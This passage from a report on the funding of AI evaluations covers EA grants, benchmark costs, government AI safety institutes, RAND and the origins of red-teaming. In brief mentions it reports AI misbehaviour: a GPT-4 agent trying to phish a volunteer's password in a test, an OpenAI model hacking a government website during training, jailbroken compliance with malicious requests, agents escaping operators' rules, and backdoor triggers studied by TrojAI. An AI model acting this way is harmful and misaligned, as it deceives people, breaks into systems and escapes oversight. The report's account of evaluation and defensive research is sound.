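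A right-or-wrong score discards much of the information from a long task. In an early test by METR's team, an agent built on GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer into giving away a password. It researched the person online and wrote a reasonable email, but its fake web page was unconvincing. A right-or-wrong score would rate this agent the same as one that did nothing. Open Philanthropy suggested giving partial credit, testing the steps separately, or counting how often a person had to help.

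The testers also added threat models, whereas MMLU started from school and professional subjects. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, its second call for better tests, Open Philanthropy went as far as asking for hacking tests that covered every stage of an attack, with scores that a reader could compare to the abilities of particular kinds of attacker. It preferred these to tests of general programming skill. It also wanted results strong enough to "rule in" a serious risk, since a model can pass an easy hacking test and still be unable to hurt anyone.

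Secrecy also became more important, because a leaked task about making a virus might help someone make one, as well as spoiling a ranking. Testers therefore had to give up some of the openness that lets others check public benchmarks and that had made ImageNet trustworthy.

### Who paid for six well-known benchmarks

MMLU had both public and effective altruist funding. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* lists a graduate fellowship for Hendrycks from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), another from Open Philanthropy, and a larger NSF award that supported the research, but gives no amounts. On the narrow count, MMLU received EA support, but it was an ordinary doctoral project with two sources of government funding.

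*TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark created by researchers at Oxford and OpenAI, tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs. The researchers described such errors as a kind of misalignment, because a model trained to imitate text on the web will imitate its mistakes. They found the models much less truthful than people, and did not expect larger models to solve the problem. The paper names no funder, though it thanks OpenAI for access to its models.

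TruthfulQA had close personal ties to the AI safety community. One of its authors, Owain Evans, worked at the partly EA-funded Future of Humanity Institute. The authors thanked Barnes for help, as well as Luca Righetti, who later worked at Open Philanthropy and contributed to its 2025 request. TruthfulQA was an alignment test published as an academic benchmark before METR's team existed.

Google and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funded HELM. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead authors, also had an NSF fellowship. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* names no EA funder. It thanks AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI for helping to make their models available, so these academics depended on companies for access, much as METR does.

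Open Philanthropy had nevertheless long funded Percy Liang, the professor who led HELM. Its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* records a grant of $1,337,600 for safety research from 2017 to 2021. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy gave a second grant of $1.5 million over three years, which it hoped would also train younger alignment researchers. HELM appeared a year into that grant. The money was for other research, but a professor's projects can share staff and ideas.

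In April 2023, five months after the HELM paper, the foundation funded HELM directly, giving $250,000 for an additional engineer, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Language Model Evaluations*. EA money therefore helped expand HELM after Google and Schmidt Futures had paid for its creation.

The people who made the other three benchmarks also had links to the AI safety community. GPQA's lead author, David Rein, later joined METR. WMDP, which uses questions about biology, chemistry and hacking as a proxy for knowledge of weapons, came from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, with many outside academics. The same two organisations made Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Hendrycks, who had led MMLU, runs the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy has supported. General support for an organisation doesn't show who paid for a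 particular test, and Scale AI had commercial reasons to take part.

### Open Philanthropy's first round of benchmark grants

Before inviting applications in 2023, Open Philanthropy considered whether measuring AI might make it more dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, who led the project, wanted better tests of what language models could do in the real world, "similar to the recent work done by ARC evals". She expected such tests to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer, for example by revealing commercial uses that attracted investment, but she thought the benefits were larger. If powerful AI was near, good tests might convince people of it, and developers could tie their precautions to the results.

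Cotra asked the question of 47 fairly senior people who had worked full time on existential risk from AI for several years. Of the 30 who answered, 11 were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, 4 had no idea, and 1 leaned against it. Many found it hard to decide, and 11 said their first instinct was to feel torn.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four who had no idea. He thought there was a good chance that evals would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security, and he doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding to a worrying result. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned in favour but would have disliked a $5 million project to train a new model on games.

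The survey is unusually direct evidence of EA influence on the field. A large funder took METR's early work as its model, then asked people in its own circle whether to fund more like it. Cotra tried to include different schools of thought, but only among people who already worked on existential risk, so a benchmark researcher with no interest in extinction would not have received the survey.

It also helps explain why Open Philanthropy is missing from METR's list of donors. Cotra was married to Paul Christiano, who ran ARC, and this conflict of interest led her to rule out ARC Evals as an applicant for grants that its own work had inspired. The exclusion covers only one round, but it means the lack of a grant is poor evidence that the foundation thought little of METR.

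The public request, in November 2023, listed METR's tasks as one example of the tests sought, alongside academic benchmarks for using the web and doing machine learning research. It excluded tests of values, ethics and fairness, and tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Critics who fear that EA money favours future catastrophes over present harms could fairly cite these exclusions, although the HELM grant a few months earlier had covered fairness as well as capabilities.

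Open Philanthropy offered between $300,000 and $3 million for each project and closed the round in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. Twelve of the grants total about $14.1 million. Five of these, worth $7.9 million, paid for tests of hacking. The largest went to Liang's group (Good Ventures, *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). Others went to a similar New York University project with a partner called New Foundry (Good Ventures, *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*) and to one under Daniel Kang (Good Ventures, *University of Illinois Foundation*).

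Other benchmarks tested whether agents could do research. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* describes a project on whether models can conduct, evaluate and replicate scientific studies. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* describes one on whether models can speed up AI research, a prospect that worries people who think AI could soon improve faster than anyone can control it.

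| Recipient | What the benchmark tests | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Percy Liang) | Hacking | $2,937,000 | Good Ventures |
| New York University | Hacking | $2,077,350 | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | Hacking | $1,721,079 | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | Scientific research | $1,700,000 | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | AI research | $1,052,500 | Good Ventures |
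| Princeton (Karthik Narasimhan) | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton (Arvind Narayanan) | AI research | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois | Hacking | $800,000 | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Mellon | Office and software work on the web | $547,452 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge | Data science | $517,693 | Open Philanthropy |
| Straumli | Hacking | $400,000 | Open Philanthropy |
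| Matthew Kenney | AI research | $397,350 | Open Philanthropy |

Universities received about 75% of this money. Many of the professors had made their names in ordinary computer science, and some had a very different outlook from the foundation's. Narayanan, for example, is well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the Cambridge project's leaders, had developed much of the formal framework that Burden uses to criticise current evaluations. Funding sceptics fitted the foundation's aim of developing tests that could change minds on both sides. A convincing test should make sceptics more worried if an agent does well and reassure worried people a little if it fails.

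Some people in the EA community objected that the round funded the progress it was supposed to measure. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded a company that builds software agents, and Narasimhan's research was also about building agents. A foundation employee had addressed this worry at the launch, saying that a team needs a capable agent to show what current models can do but should put most of its effort into measurement.

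Governments soon used at least two benchmarks from the round. According to Open Philanthropy, the British and American AI safety institutes used LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. EA money therefore paid for some of the tests that government scientists ran. By early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories.

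### The 2025 request and the share that went to evaluation

Open Philanthropy issued its second request in early 2025 in response to this rapid ageing. It asked for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer, and for research on how to interpret scores and how outsiders could test a model without weakening the developer's security. It encouraged applicants to use Inspect, the British government's software, and to keep part of each test private. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute commented on drafts of the request, so likely users of the new tests helped specify them.

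The foundation has not published a total for this round. One grant record that mentions the round is Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*, which lists $1,922,145 over two years for Tatsunori Hashimoto's group to develop measures less easily swayed by a model's style. Open Philanthropy also gave $615,000 to Kang at Illinois for work on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to show that a test result came from a particular model without sharing the model's weights. The project closely fits the second request, though it may not have been funded through it.

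Hashimoto's group received another $880,000 from Open Philanthropy for a large experiment on whether AI agents can think up research projects. Together with the grants for the HELM engineer and Liang's hacking benchmark, this brings Stanford's recorded evaluation funding from the foundation to about $6 million. Apollo, the independent tester it supported most directly, received $3.7 million. Much of the largest EA funder's spending on evaluation therefore went outside the testing nonprofits.

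In late 2024, an outside analyst sorted the foundation's public grant database by topic and found that evaluation and benchmarking made up about $19 million, or 68%, of its $28 million in technical AI safety grants that year. The analyst had to judge each grant's topic from a short description, counted multi-year grants entirely in the year of the award, and did not have data for the full year. More importantly, the $25 million benchmark round was closing at the time and could account for nearly all of the $19 million, so the 68% probably reflects one large funding round more than a lasting preference for evaluation.

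The percentage also depends on which total is used. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 across technical safety, security and training people for the field. The $19 million is about 11% of that, though this is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different sets of grants. Even so, the difference shows that reading 68% as a share of all AI safety money would be misleading.

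The wider total rose to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving expected it to pass $1 billion in 2026. The funder gives no separate figure for evaluation. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Irving. Redwood Research, best known for its work on controlling untrustworthy models, was to receive more than $70 million over two years. Evaluation may well have received more money than ever in 2026 but a smaller share of the total than in 2024.

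### Academic and company money

Academic grants for similar work can be much smaller. The National Science Foundation's grant to Cornell for *Evaluation Concepts for Assessing and Improving Large Language Models* is $300,000 over three years. That is $100,000 a year, compared with about $960,000 a year for Hashimoto's Open Philanthropy grant for robust benchmarks. The Cornell award is part of a joint project, so partner universities may have their own awards, and a single grant doesn't show how much the NSF spends on evaluation in total. Still, the difference may help explain why a professor with no interest in effective altruism might apply to Open Philanthropy.

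Companies have offered money too, usually without saying how much. Anthropic launched a programme in 2024 to pay outsiders for new evaluations. Data Phoenix's *Anthropic launches an initiative to fund third-party AI evaluations* lists what Anthropic wanted, including difficult tasks, expert baselines, realistic threat models and fewer multiple-choice questions. These are close to Open Philanthropy's criteria. The two may have influenced each other, or both may have noticed the same faults in older tests. Several developers also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which had about $10 million, less than half the size of Open Philanthropy's first round alone.

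The Schmidts' philanthropy is harder to measure. It helped pay for HELM and later supported METR and a mathematics benchmark, but the amounts for all three are unpublished. It did not originate in EA, and its early support for HELM is good evidence that rich donors outside EA were willing to pay for AI evaluation before ChatGPT drew a rush of interest.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI depends heavily on one EA funder but has also worked for many of the companies it studies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $25.1 million from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and July 2026. Coefficient Giving then approved a three-year, $68 million renewal. Epoch recorded $22.7 million in October 2026, which is almost exactly a third of the renewal and so is probably the first year's payment.

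Including that payment, Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. The broad count, which adds the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn, is 98%. The remaining donors gave between $80,000 and $400,000 each. These percentages exclude gifts below $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no listed amount, and all of Epoch's paid work, so EA's share of Epoch's total income must be lower.

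Epoch's paid work has included evaluating models for Google DeepMind and xAI, running a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic, and advising the British government and the European AI Office. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants would and insists on editorial control over anything it publishes. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. METR, by contrast, refuses payment from AI companies.

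OpenAI paid for the development of Epoch's best-known benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that range from doctoral level to open research questions. Epoch released it in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's funding. At the time, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25%. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned only then that OpenAI had paid for them.

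OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and it kept back a separate set to check the results. But a benchmark's credibility depends on keeping the answers from the companies it tests, and OpenAI had funded this one and could see many of its answers. Epoch apologised in January 2025. It said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians.

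Coefficient Giving's predecessor gave $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot version made of unsolved problems. Epoch AI also lists OpenAI as a partner in 2026 for an audit of the benchmark's data and for software to check answers to the unsolved problems.

FrontierMath does not test for a dangerous ability, except loosely, in that a model able to do research mathematics might also be good at other research. A narrow definition of the evaluation field could exclude it, along with most of Epoch's EA money. Under a wider definition, Epoch shows why the source of an organisation's budget may be a poor guide to a particular test. An EA foundation provided most of Epoch's funding, but money from an AI company compromised FrontierMath, its most famous benchmark.

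## What governments and national security bodies contributed

Governments scored AI programs for decades before METR existed. American defence and standards agencies used public money to work out how an outsider could fairly test rival developers' programs. From 2023, Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The British institute soon had far more money than any independent tester, but the American one is so small that private donors outspend it.

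### Shared tests since the 1980s

In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid several groups to build programs that understood speech. According to a history by Geoffrois (2004), the groups worked on the same task but measured their results on different recordings, so one program might have made fewer errors only because its speakers were clearer. NATO researchers put together a common set of recordings in the early 1980s, but nobody had a strong reason to use it. DARPA could give researchers a reason because it funded their work, and in the mid-1980s it began joint test campaigns with the agency now called NIST.

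DARPA's researchers discussed plans for these tests at a meeting in autumn 1986. By June 1988, according to Pallett, who worked at the standards agency, every program transcribed speech from the same recorded collection and gave its answers in the same format. Earlier rounds had included live tests, but that month's round used only recordings, which testers could replay as often as they liked.

A standard procedure then lined up each transcript with the correct one and counted the mistakes. The usual measure is the word error rate:

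word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words the person said. Suppose someone says "the ship will leave the harbour at six this evening", and the program writes "the ship will leave harbour at sixty this evening". It has dropped one word and got another wrong, so its error rate is 2/10, or 20%.

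By 1993 the campaign had eleven participating groups, a main test that all of them took, and optional tests on particular problems, such as speech recorded in different conditions from the training data. For a later campaign, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported a lowest error rate of 13.5% on news broadcasts, down from 16.2% a year earlier. Among programs that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording, the lowest error rate was 16.1%, so the time limit raised the error rate by almost as much as a year of progress had lowered it. People who test AI agents today also have to decide how much computing to allow.

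NIST extended the approach to search engines in 1992 with its yearly Text Retrieval Conference. No one could read a million documents to find every relevant one, so each group submitted its best results, and NIST's assessors judged only the documents near the top of at least one group's list and treated the rest as irrelevant. This made large tests practical, but it could penalise a later program for finding relevant documents that the earlier ones had missed.

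NIST kept its test data more secret for face recognition. The US military had begun a testing programme in 1993, and in NIST's later tests companies gave NIST their software to run on photographs the companies never saw. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs on about 18 million photographs from police files, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Many of the programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A government laboratory had tested AI products for a serious harm without any help from the AI safety community, using photographs that no charity could have assembled.

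These campaigns established that the scorer should not be a competitor, everyone should face the same test, and entrants should not see the answers. The idea of an outside examiner therefore existed before METR and Apollo. But the older campaigns offered little guidance on elicitation, because DARPA's entrants wanted high scores and so had reason to show their programs at their best.

### Programmes on attacks against machine learning

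Two later American programmes came closer to AI safety. DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019, and research teams worked on it for about four years. They studied attacks such as a printed pattern that makes an image-recognition program miss the object beside it. Some teams built defences and others attacked them. The attackers needed to know how each defence worked, because a defence that stops every known attack can still fail against someone who has studied it. The programme also released software for running these attacks, so researchers could test different defences against the same ones.

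IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched TrojAI the same year to find hidden triggers in trained models. For example, an attacker might tamper with a model's training so that it reads road signs correctly unless a sign has a small yellow sticker. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this because the test photographs have no stickers.

NIST ran TrojAI's tests. It trained large numbers of models, put triggers in some of them, and asked research teams for software that could tell which ones had triggers. The software gave each model a probability p of having a trigger, and NIST scored it with a standard penalty for confident mistakes:

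penalty = −ln(p) if the model has a trigger, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

NIST ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen, as it did with face recognition software. The detectors' scores are log losses, so lower is better. A detector that answers 50% every time scores about 0.69. On a tampered model, a detector scores 0.05 if it puts the chance of a trigger at 95%, and 3.0 if it puts the chance at 5%.

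The government's TrojAI program studied models that behave well only under some conditions before Apollo took an interest in them, but it looked for triggers that a person had planted rather than hidden aims that nobody intended.

Critics saw a personal link to EA even in this programme. Jeff Alstott, who managed TrojAI at IARPA, later moved to the think tank RAND, and Politico counted Alstott among RAND's effective altruists. TrojAI's funding was still entirely public, and its test procedure came from NIST.

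### The British institute

The British government set aside an initial £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on the models behind chatbots. That was about $125 million at the time, roughly 36 times the recorded grants to ARC Evals that year. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

In September 2023 the taskforce announced partnerships with ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project and Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits, a commercial security company that had worked on DARPA programmes, was the only one of the four without money from EA donors. Apollo Research became a partner that autumn. The government began with a large budget and few testers, and turned first to groups that EA donors had helped to build.

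The institute soon had its own staff and tools, and in May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that controls how the model attempts them, and a scorer that marks the results. A tester can keep the same hacking tasks and scorer but change the solver, for example to let the model use a web browser or try again after a mistake. This makes it easier to tell whether a low score came from the model or a poor set-up.

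METR later began moving its work to Inspect, which British taxpayers had funded, and Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder, recommended the tool to applicants.

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before public release, but companies give it access voluntarily. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access. A government may get such promises more easily than a small nonprofit, since it can threaten regulation and offer security advice. Still, ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 before release without any official powers.

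The institute has a secure budget by the standards of this field. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that it would receive £240 million. DSIT, the government department that runs the institute, plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, after £66 million in 2025/26. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spends all of that within the same four years, its total for the period will rise by half.

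The announcement came two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Earlier that autumn, news had emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website during training. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the money as protection against threats to infrastructure, public services and businesses, and added £165 million for AI and biosecurity. These are ordinary reasons for government spending, and the government could have reached them without the literature on existential risk.

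The British institute has also awarded more than £15 million in grants for external research, including to METR. Taxpayers therefore now provide some of the funding for evaluators with EA origins, so these groups' current budgets don't reliably show who started them.

### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute opened at NIST after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, to develop tests and guidelines for advanced models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release. That winter, it and its British counterpart jointly tested two of those models. The American team gave OpenAI's o1 the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a benchmark funded by Open Philanthropy. o1 solved 45% of them, and the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%.

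The Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with a new mandate that emphasised national security and American competitiveness. CAISI's report on the Chinese company DeepSeek that September shows how a sponsor's interests can affect the choice of tests. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. It also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's claims, something METR and Apollo had shown no interest in testing.

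The centre is one of the smallest parts of NIST. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reported that it received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. The IFP, a Washington think tank, put its operating budget at $15 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave $11 million. The sources may differ in what they count, such as staff or money borrowed from elsewhere in the agency. On any of these figures, the centre costs less than 2% of what NIST spends on its laboratories.

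CAISI is only part of NIST's work on AI. Congress gave NIST $55 million in 2026 for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST began another testing programme in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. This programme continues the older practice of using hidden photographs and hidden models, and shows no obvious EA influence.

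The administration has asked for $28 million for CAISI in 2027, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Gates and Szakal list the work this would pay for, including tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysis of advanced Chinese models. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

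In autumn 2026 the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it had no permanent head by November and had stopped publishing its research. One director, hired in April, lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office.

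Some critics feared that officials might now soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention. Public funding does not by itself make an evaluator independent, because a government can withdraw its money, as a philanthropist can, and can also replace an institute's director and decide what it publishes.

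Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice complained to the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Critics of EA have made almost the same complaint about its donors. Security officials had their own reasons to care about hacking and weapons, so EA money alone can't explain a focus on catastrophe.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes guidance that the centre wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency for cases where an AI agent escapes its operator's rules during training or testing. The ten voluntary practices include shutting the agent down and confirming that it is contained before it resumes work. The AI safety community had worried about escaping models for years, but the practices draw largely on NIST's existing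 procedures for computer break-ins, along with the centre's own tests of advanced models.

The centre also relies on industry. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, which it developed with the centre. Its 600 chemistry questions ask for knowledge that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that about 30 models averaged roughly 50%, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The test is meant to help measure how much a model helps a beginner, but a score on expert questions is only indirect evidence of that, because a beginner may not understand the answer or be able to act on it.

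### Nuclear secrets and other knowledge that charities lack

Tests for nuclear risk depend on governments more than any other kind of evaluation does. A tester has to know which answers would help someone build a weapon, and in the United States much of that knowledge is secret by law. A private group might commit a crime by writing realistic questions and answers, but without the secret information it could not tell a dangerous answer from a confident but wrong one.

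Anthropic asked the US Department of Energy for help. From 2024, specialists at the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tested Claude models in a classified setting. Anthropic did not publish the detailed results, but it could use what the specialists were allowed to share to build a filter that separates dangerous questions from harmless ones, such as those about reactors or medical isotopes.

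The agency's important contribution was a list of warning signs that was safe to share, which funding from Open Philanthropy or Jaan Tallinn could not have bought. Anthropic used the list to write several hundred artificial questions. In tests on these, the filter caught about 95% of the dangerous questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real users ask much stranger questions, so the filter might do worse in practice.

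Governments' advantage is less clear in biology and hacking, where private consultancies and universities also have experts and published papers contain much of what a tester needs. Governments still know more about what particular terrorist groups or foreign hackers can already do, which helps in judging how much difference a model would make. The British institute has close access to such knowledge. In early 2026 its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*.

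Most of the institutes' published results did not require secret information. A university could have run o1 on Cybench if OpenAI had provided early access, and much of the DeepSeek report used public benchmarks on models that anyone could download. Published reports probably understate the government's special contribution, because classified findings are the least likely to appear in them.

### Europe's contracts

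The European Union has mostly bought evaluation from outside contractors. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European AI Office, which oversees these requirements, needed technical help and invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total.

The contracts cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and wider risks to society. Another covers software for testing agents. METR's contract to advise on loss of control is part of this effort. The money is small compared with the donations METR has recently received. The law matters more than the contracts because it gives every large developer in the European market a reason to pay for tests. The law has also made loss of control, once a concern of a few existential-risk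 researchers, a subject of public procurement.

### When public money overtook philanthropy

The table compares the main public budgets with the recorded gifts for independent testing and benchmarks. Dollar figures for Britain use an exchange rate of $1.25 to the pound for 2023 and $1.33 for later years. The later rate is consistent with the Associated Press estimate that the American centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

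| Year | Main public budgets | Recorded gifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million ($125 million) to start the British taskforce, for more than one year | About $6.4 million for ARC Evals and Apollo |
| 2024 | $10 million for the US institute, plus British spending from earlier commitments | About $44 million for METR, Apollo and Open Philanthropy's benchmark round |
| 2025 | £66 million ($88 million) for the British institute and $10 million for the American one | About $3.7 million from Tallinn for METR and four newer evaluators, with other gifts not added up |
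| 2026 | £60 million ($80 million) for the British institute and $10 million for the American one, before Britain's extra £120 million | About $94 million for METR and Epoch |

Public money overtook philanthropy in the spring of 2023, almost as soon as governments entered the field. The British taskforce's first budget was about 20 times what ARC Evals and Apollo received that year. Philanthropy had paid for the tests that came before the taskforce.

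By 2026 philanthropic and government funding were close again, with the gifts to METR and Epoch slightly above the institutes' regular budgets. This comparison overstates philanthropy's share, because METR may receive its money over several years, some of that money comes from the British institute, and most of Epoch's work does not test for dangerous abilities. It also leaves out the extra £120 million the British government has promised, though that may take years to spend.

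The public funding figures, by contrast, include too much. The £60 million covers the British institute's grants and salaries for research on making models safer, as well as for testing them. The table omits the European contracts and NIST's other AI research. It also omits the AI companies' testing budgets, which may be larger than everything in it.

In Britain, the state is by far the largest funder of AI testing. In the United States, private donors may provide more than the government does, since METR's recent funding commitments alone equal about seven years of the official centre's budget.

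### RAND

RAND is difficult to classify because it belongs to both the defence establishment and the EA funding network. The US Army Air Forces started it as a project in 1946, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Its researchers spent much of the Cold War on nuclear strategy. Its AI work has included an early study of biological risk and a partnership with METR on Canary, the testing project funded by The Audacious Project.

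The federal government still provides most of RAND's funding. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of federal contractors, lists RAND's contract revenue as $262.9 million, of which $171 million, or 65%, came from defence. RAND's total revenue was $356.2 million in the 2022 fiscal year, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog that took its figures from RAND's website.

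Open Philanthropy began making large gifts to RAND soon afterwards. The first, in April 2023, funded a training programme in technology policy and a pool of money for research that policymakers might need. Another gift supported biosecurity. Open Philanthropy gave a larger amount for emerging technology that October, and in 2024 it gave money to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' records of its *RAND Corporation* grants list one more gift from 2024 and another from 2025.

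| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| Probably 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Policy training, graduate school, research on China and a research fund |

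These gifts total $41 million, or $27 million without the biosecurity gift. The true total may be higher, because the August 2024 record refers to further support that July. The broad count adds about $1 million from Tallinn in 2025 for the same policy centre, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

A claim also circulates that Open Philanthropy gave $10 million in 2025 specifically for AI evaluation and testing, but the funder's May 2025 record differs in both amount and purpose. The closest amount is the $10.5 million from October 2023, which someone may have rounded and misdated. The $10 million could also be a separate grant, but without a matching record from the funder, it is safer to leave it out.

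The recorded gifts were all for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to allocate, and none was specifically for testing models. RAND pays for research related to Canary with money from The Audacious Project and some of its own discretionary funds. Some EA money could have reached evaluation through those discretionary funds, though no public record shows that it did.

Canary's main grant is easier to trace. METR expected about $17 million of the $38 million, which leaves about $21 million for RAND. On the public record, this is RAND's largest identifiable sum for testing, and it came from a collective of mostly conventional philanthropists rather than from Open Philanthropy or the Pentagon. Matheny called Canary the first RAND project to apply its methods to advanced AI systems while developers were still building them.

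Matheny had also worked on both sides of this boundary before taking over RAND, having worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, run IARPA and served in the White House. Open Philanthropy cited his government work as one reason for its gifts. The government had already trusted him to run an intelligence research agency, so RAND's interest in AI risk might well have grown under his leadership without the money, though probably more slowly.

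The gifts attracted attention because RAND also advised the government on testing. In the September 2024 letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help in drafting Biden's order on AI. A RAND spokesperson later said its part was to make initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz singled out section 4, which directed NIST to write testing guidelines and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety results. Matheny's statement is good evidence that RAND took part, but it does not show whether the section would have been much different without RAND.

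Members of Congress also objected to NIST's plan to fund AI safety research at RAND. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy earlier in 2023 and that some people inside RAND were uneasy about it. The gifts in the table that probably date from 2023 total $30 million, or about 8% of RAND's 2022 revenue. That is too little to turn RAND, a defence contractor, into an EA organisation, but it was enough to matter a great deal to one of its policy centres, so most of the argument about RAND should be about that centre.

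## Whether "evals" were a new practice or renamed red-teaming

Early dangerous-capability evaluations borrowed much from red-teaming, including the habit of thinking like an attacker and, in one famous case, the name. But they were more than renamed red-teaming. Evaluators treated the model as a possible attacker instead of a target, and they gradually added scores, control groups and human baselines, mostly from other fields. This distinction matters less for EA's share of the credit than it might seem, because people with EA links also helped bring red-teaming to AI.

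### From war games to chatbots

The Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game called Kriegsspiel in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia's forces and red pieces for the enemy's, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term "red team". It also mentions a much older precedent, the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

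During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The players had to work out what an enemy might do, which is a different task from looking for weaknesses in a defense.

In computer security, red-teaming became the job of breaking into a system to find its weaknesses. US Air Force teams did this to shared computers in the early 1970s, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to test classified systems. Companies later hired "tiger teams" to test their systems. A modern security red team may search for flaws in software, send employees fake emails and try to walk into the building.

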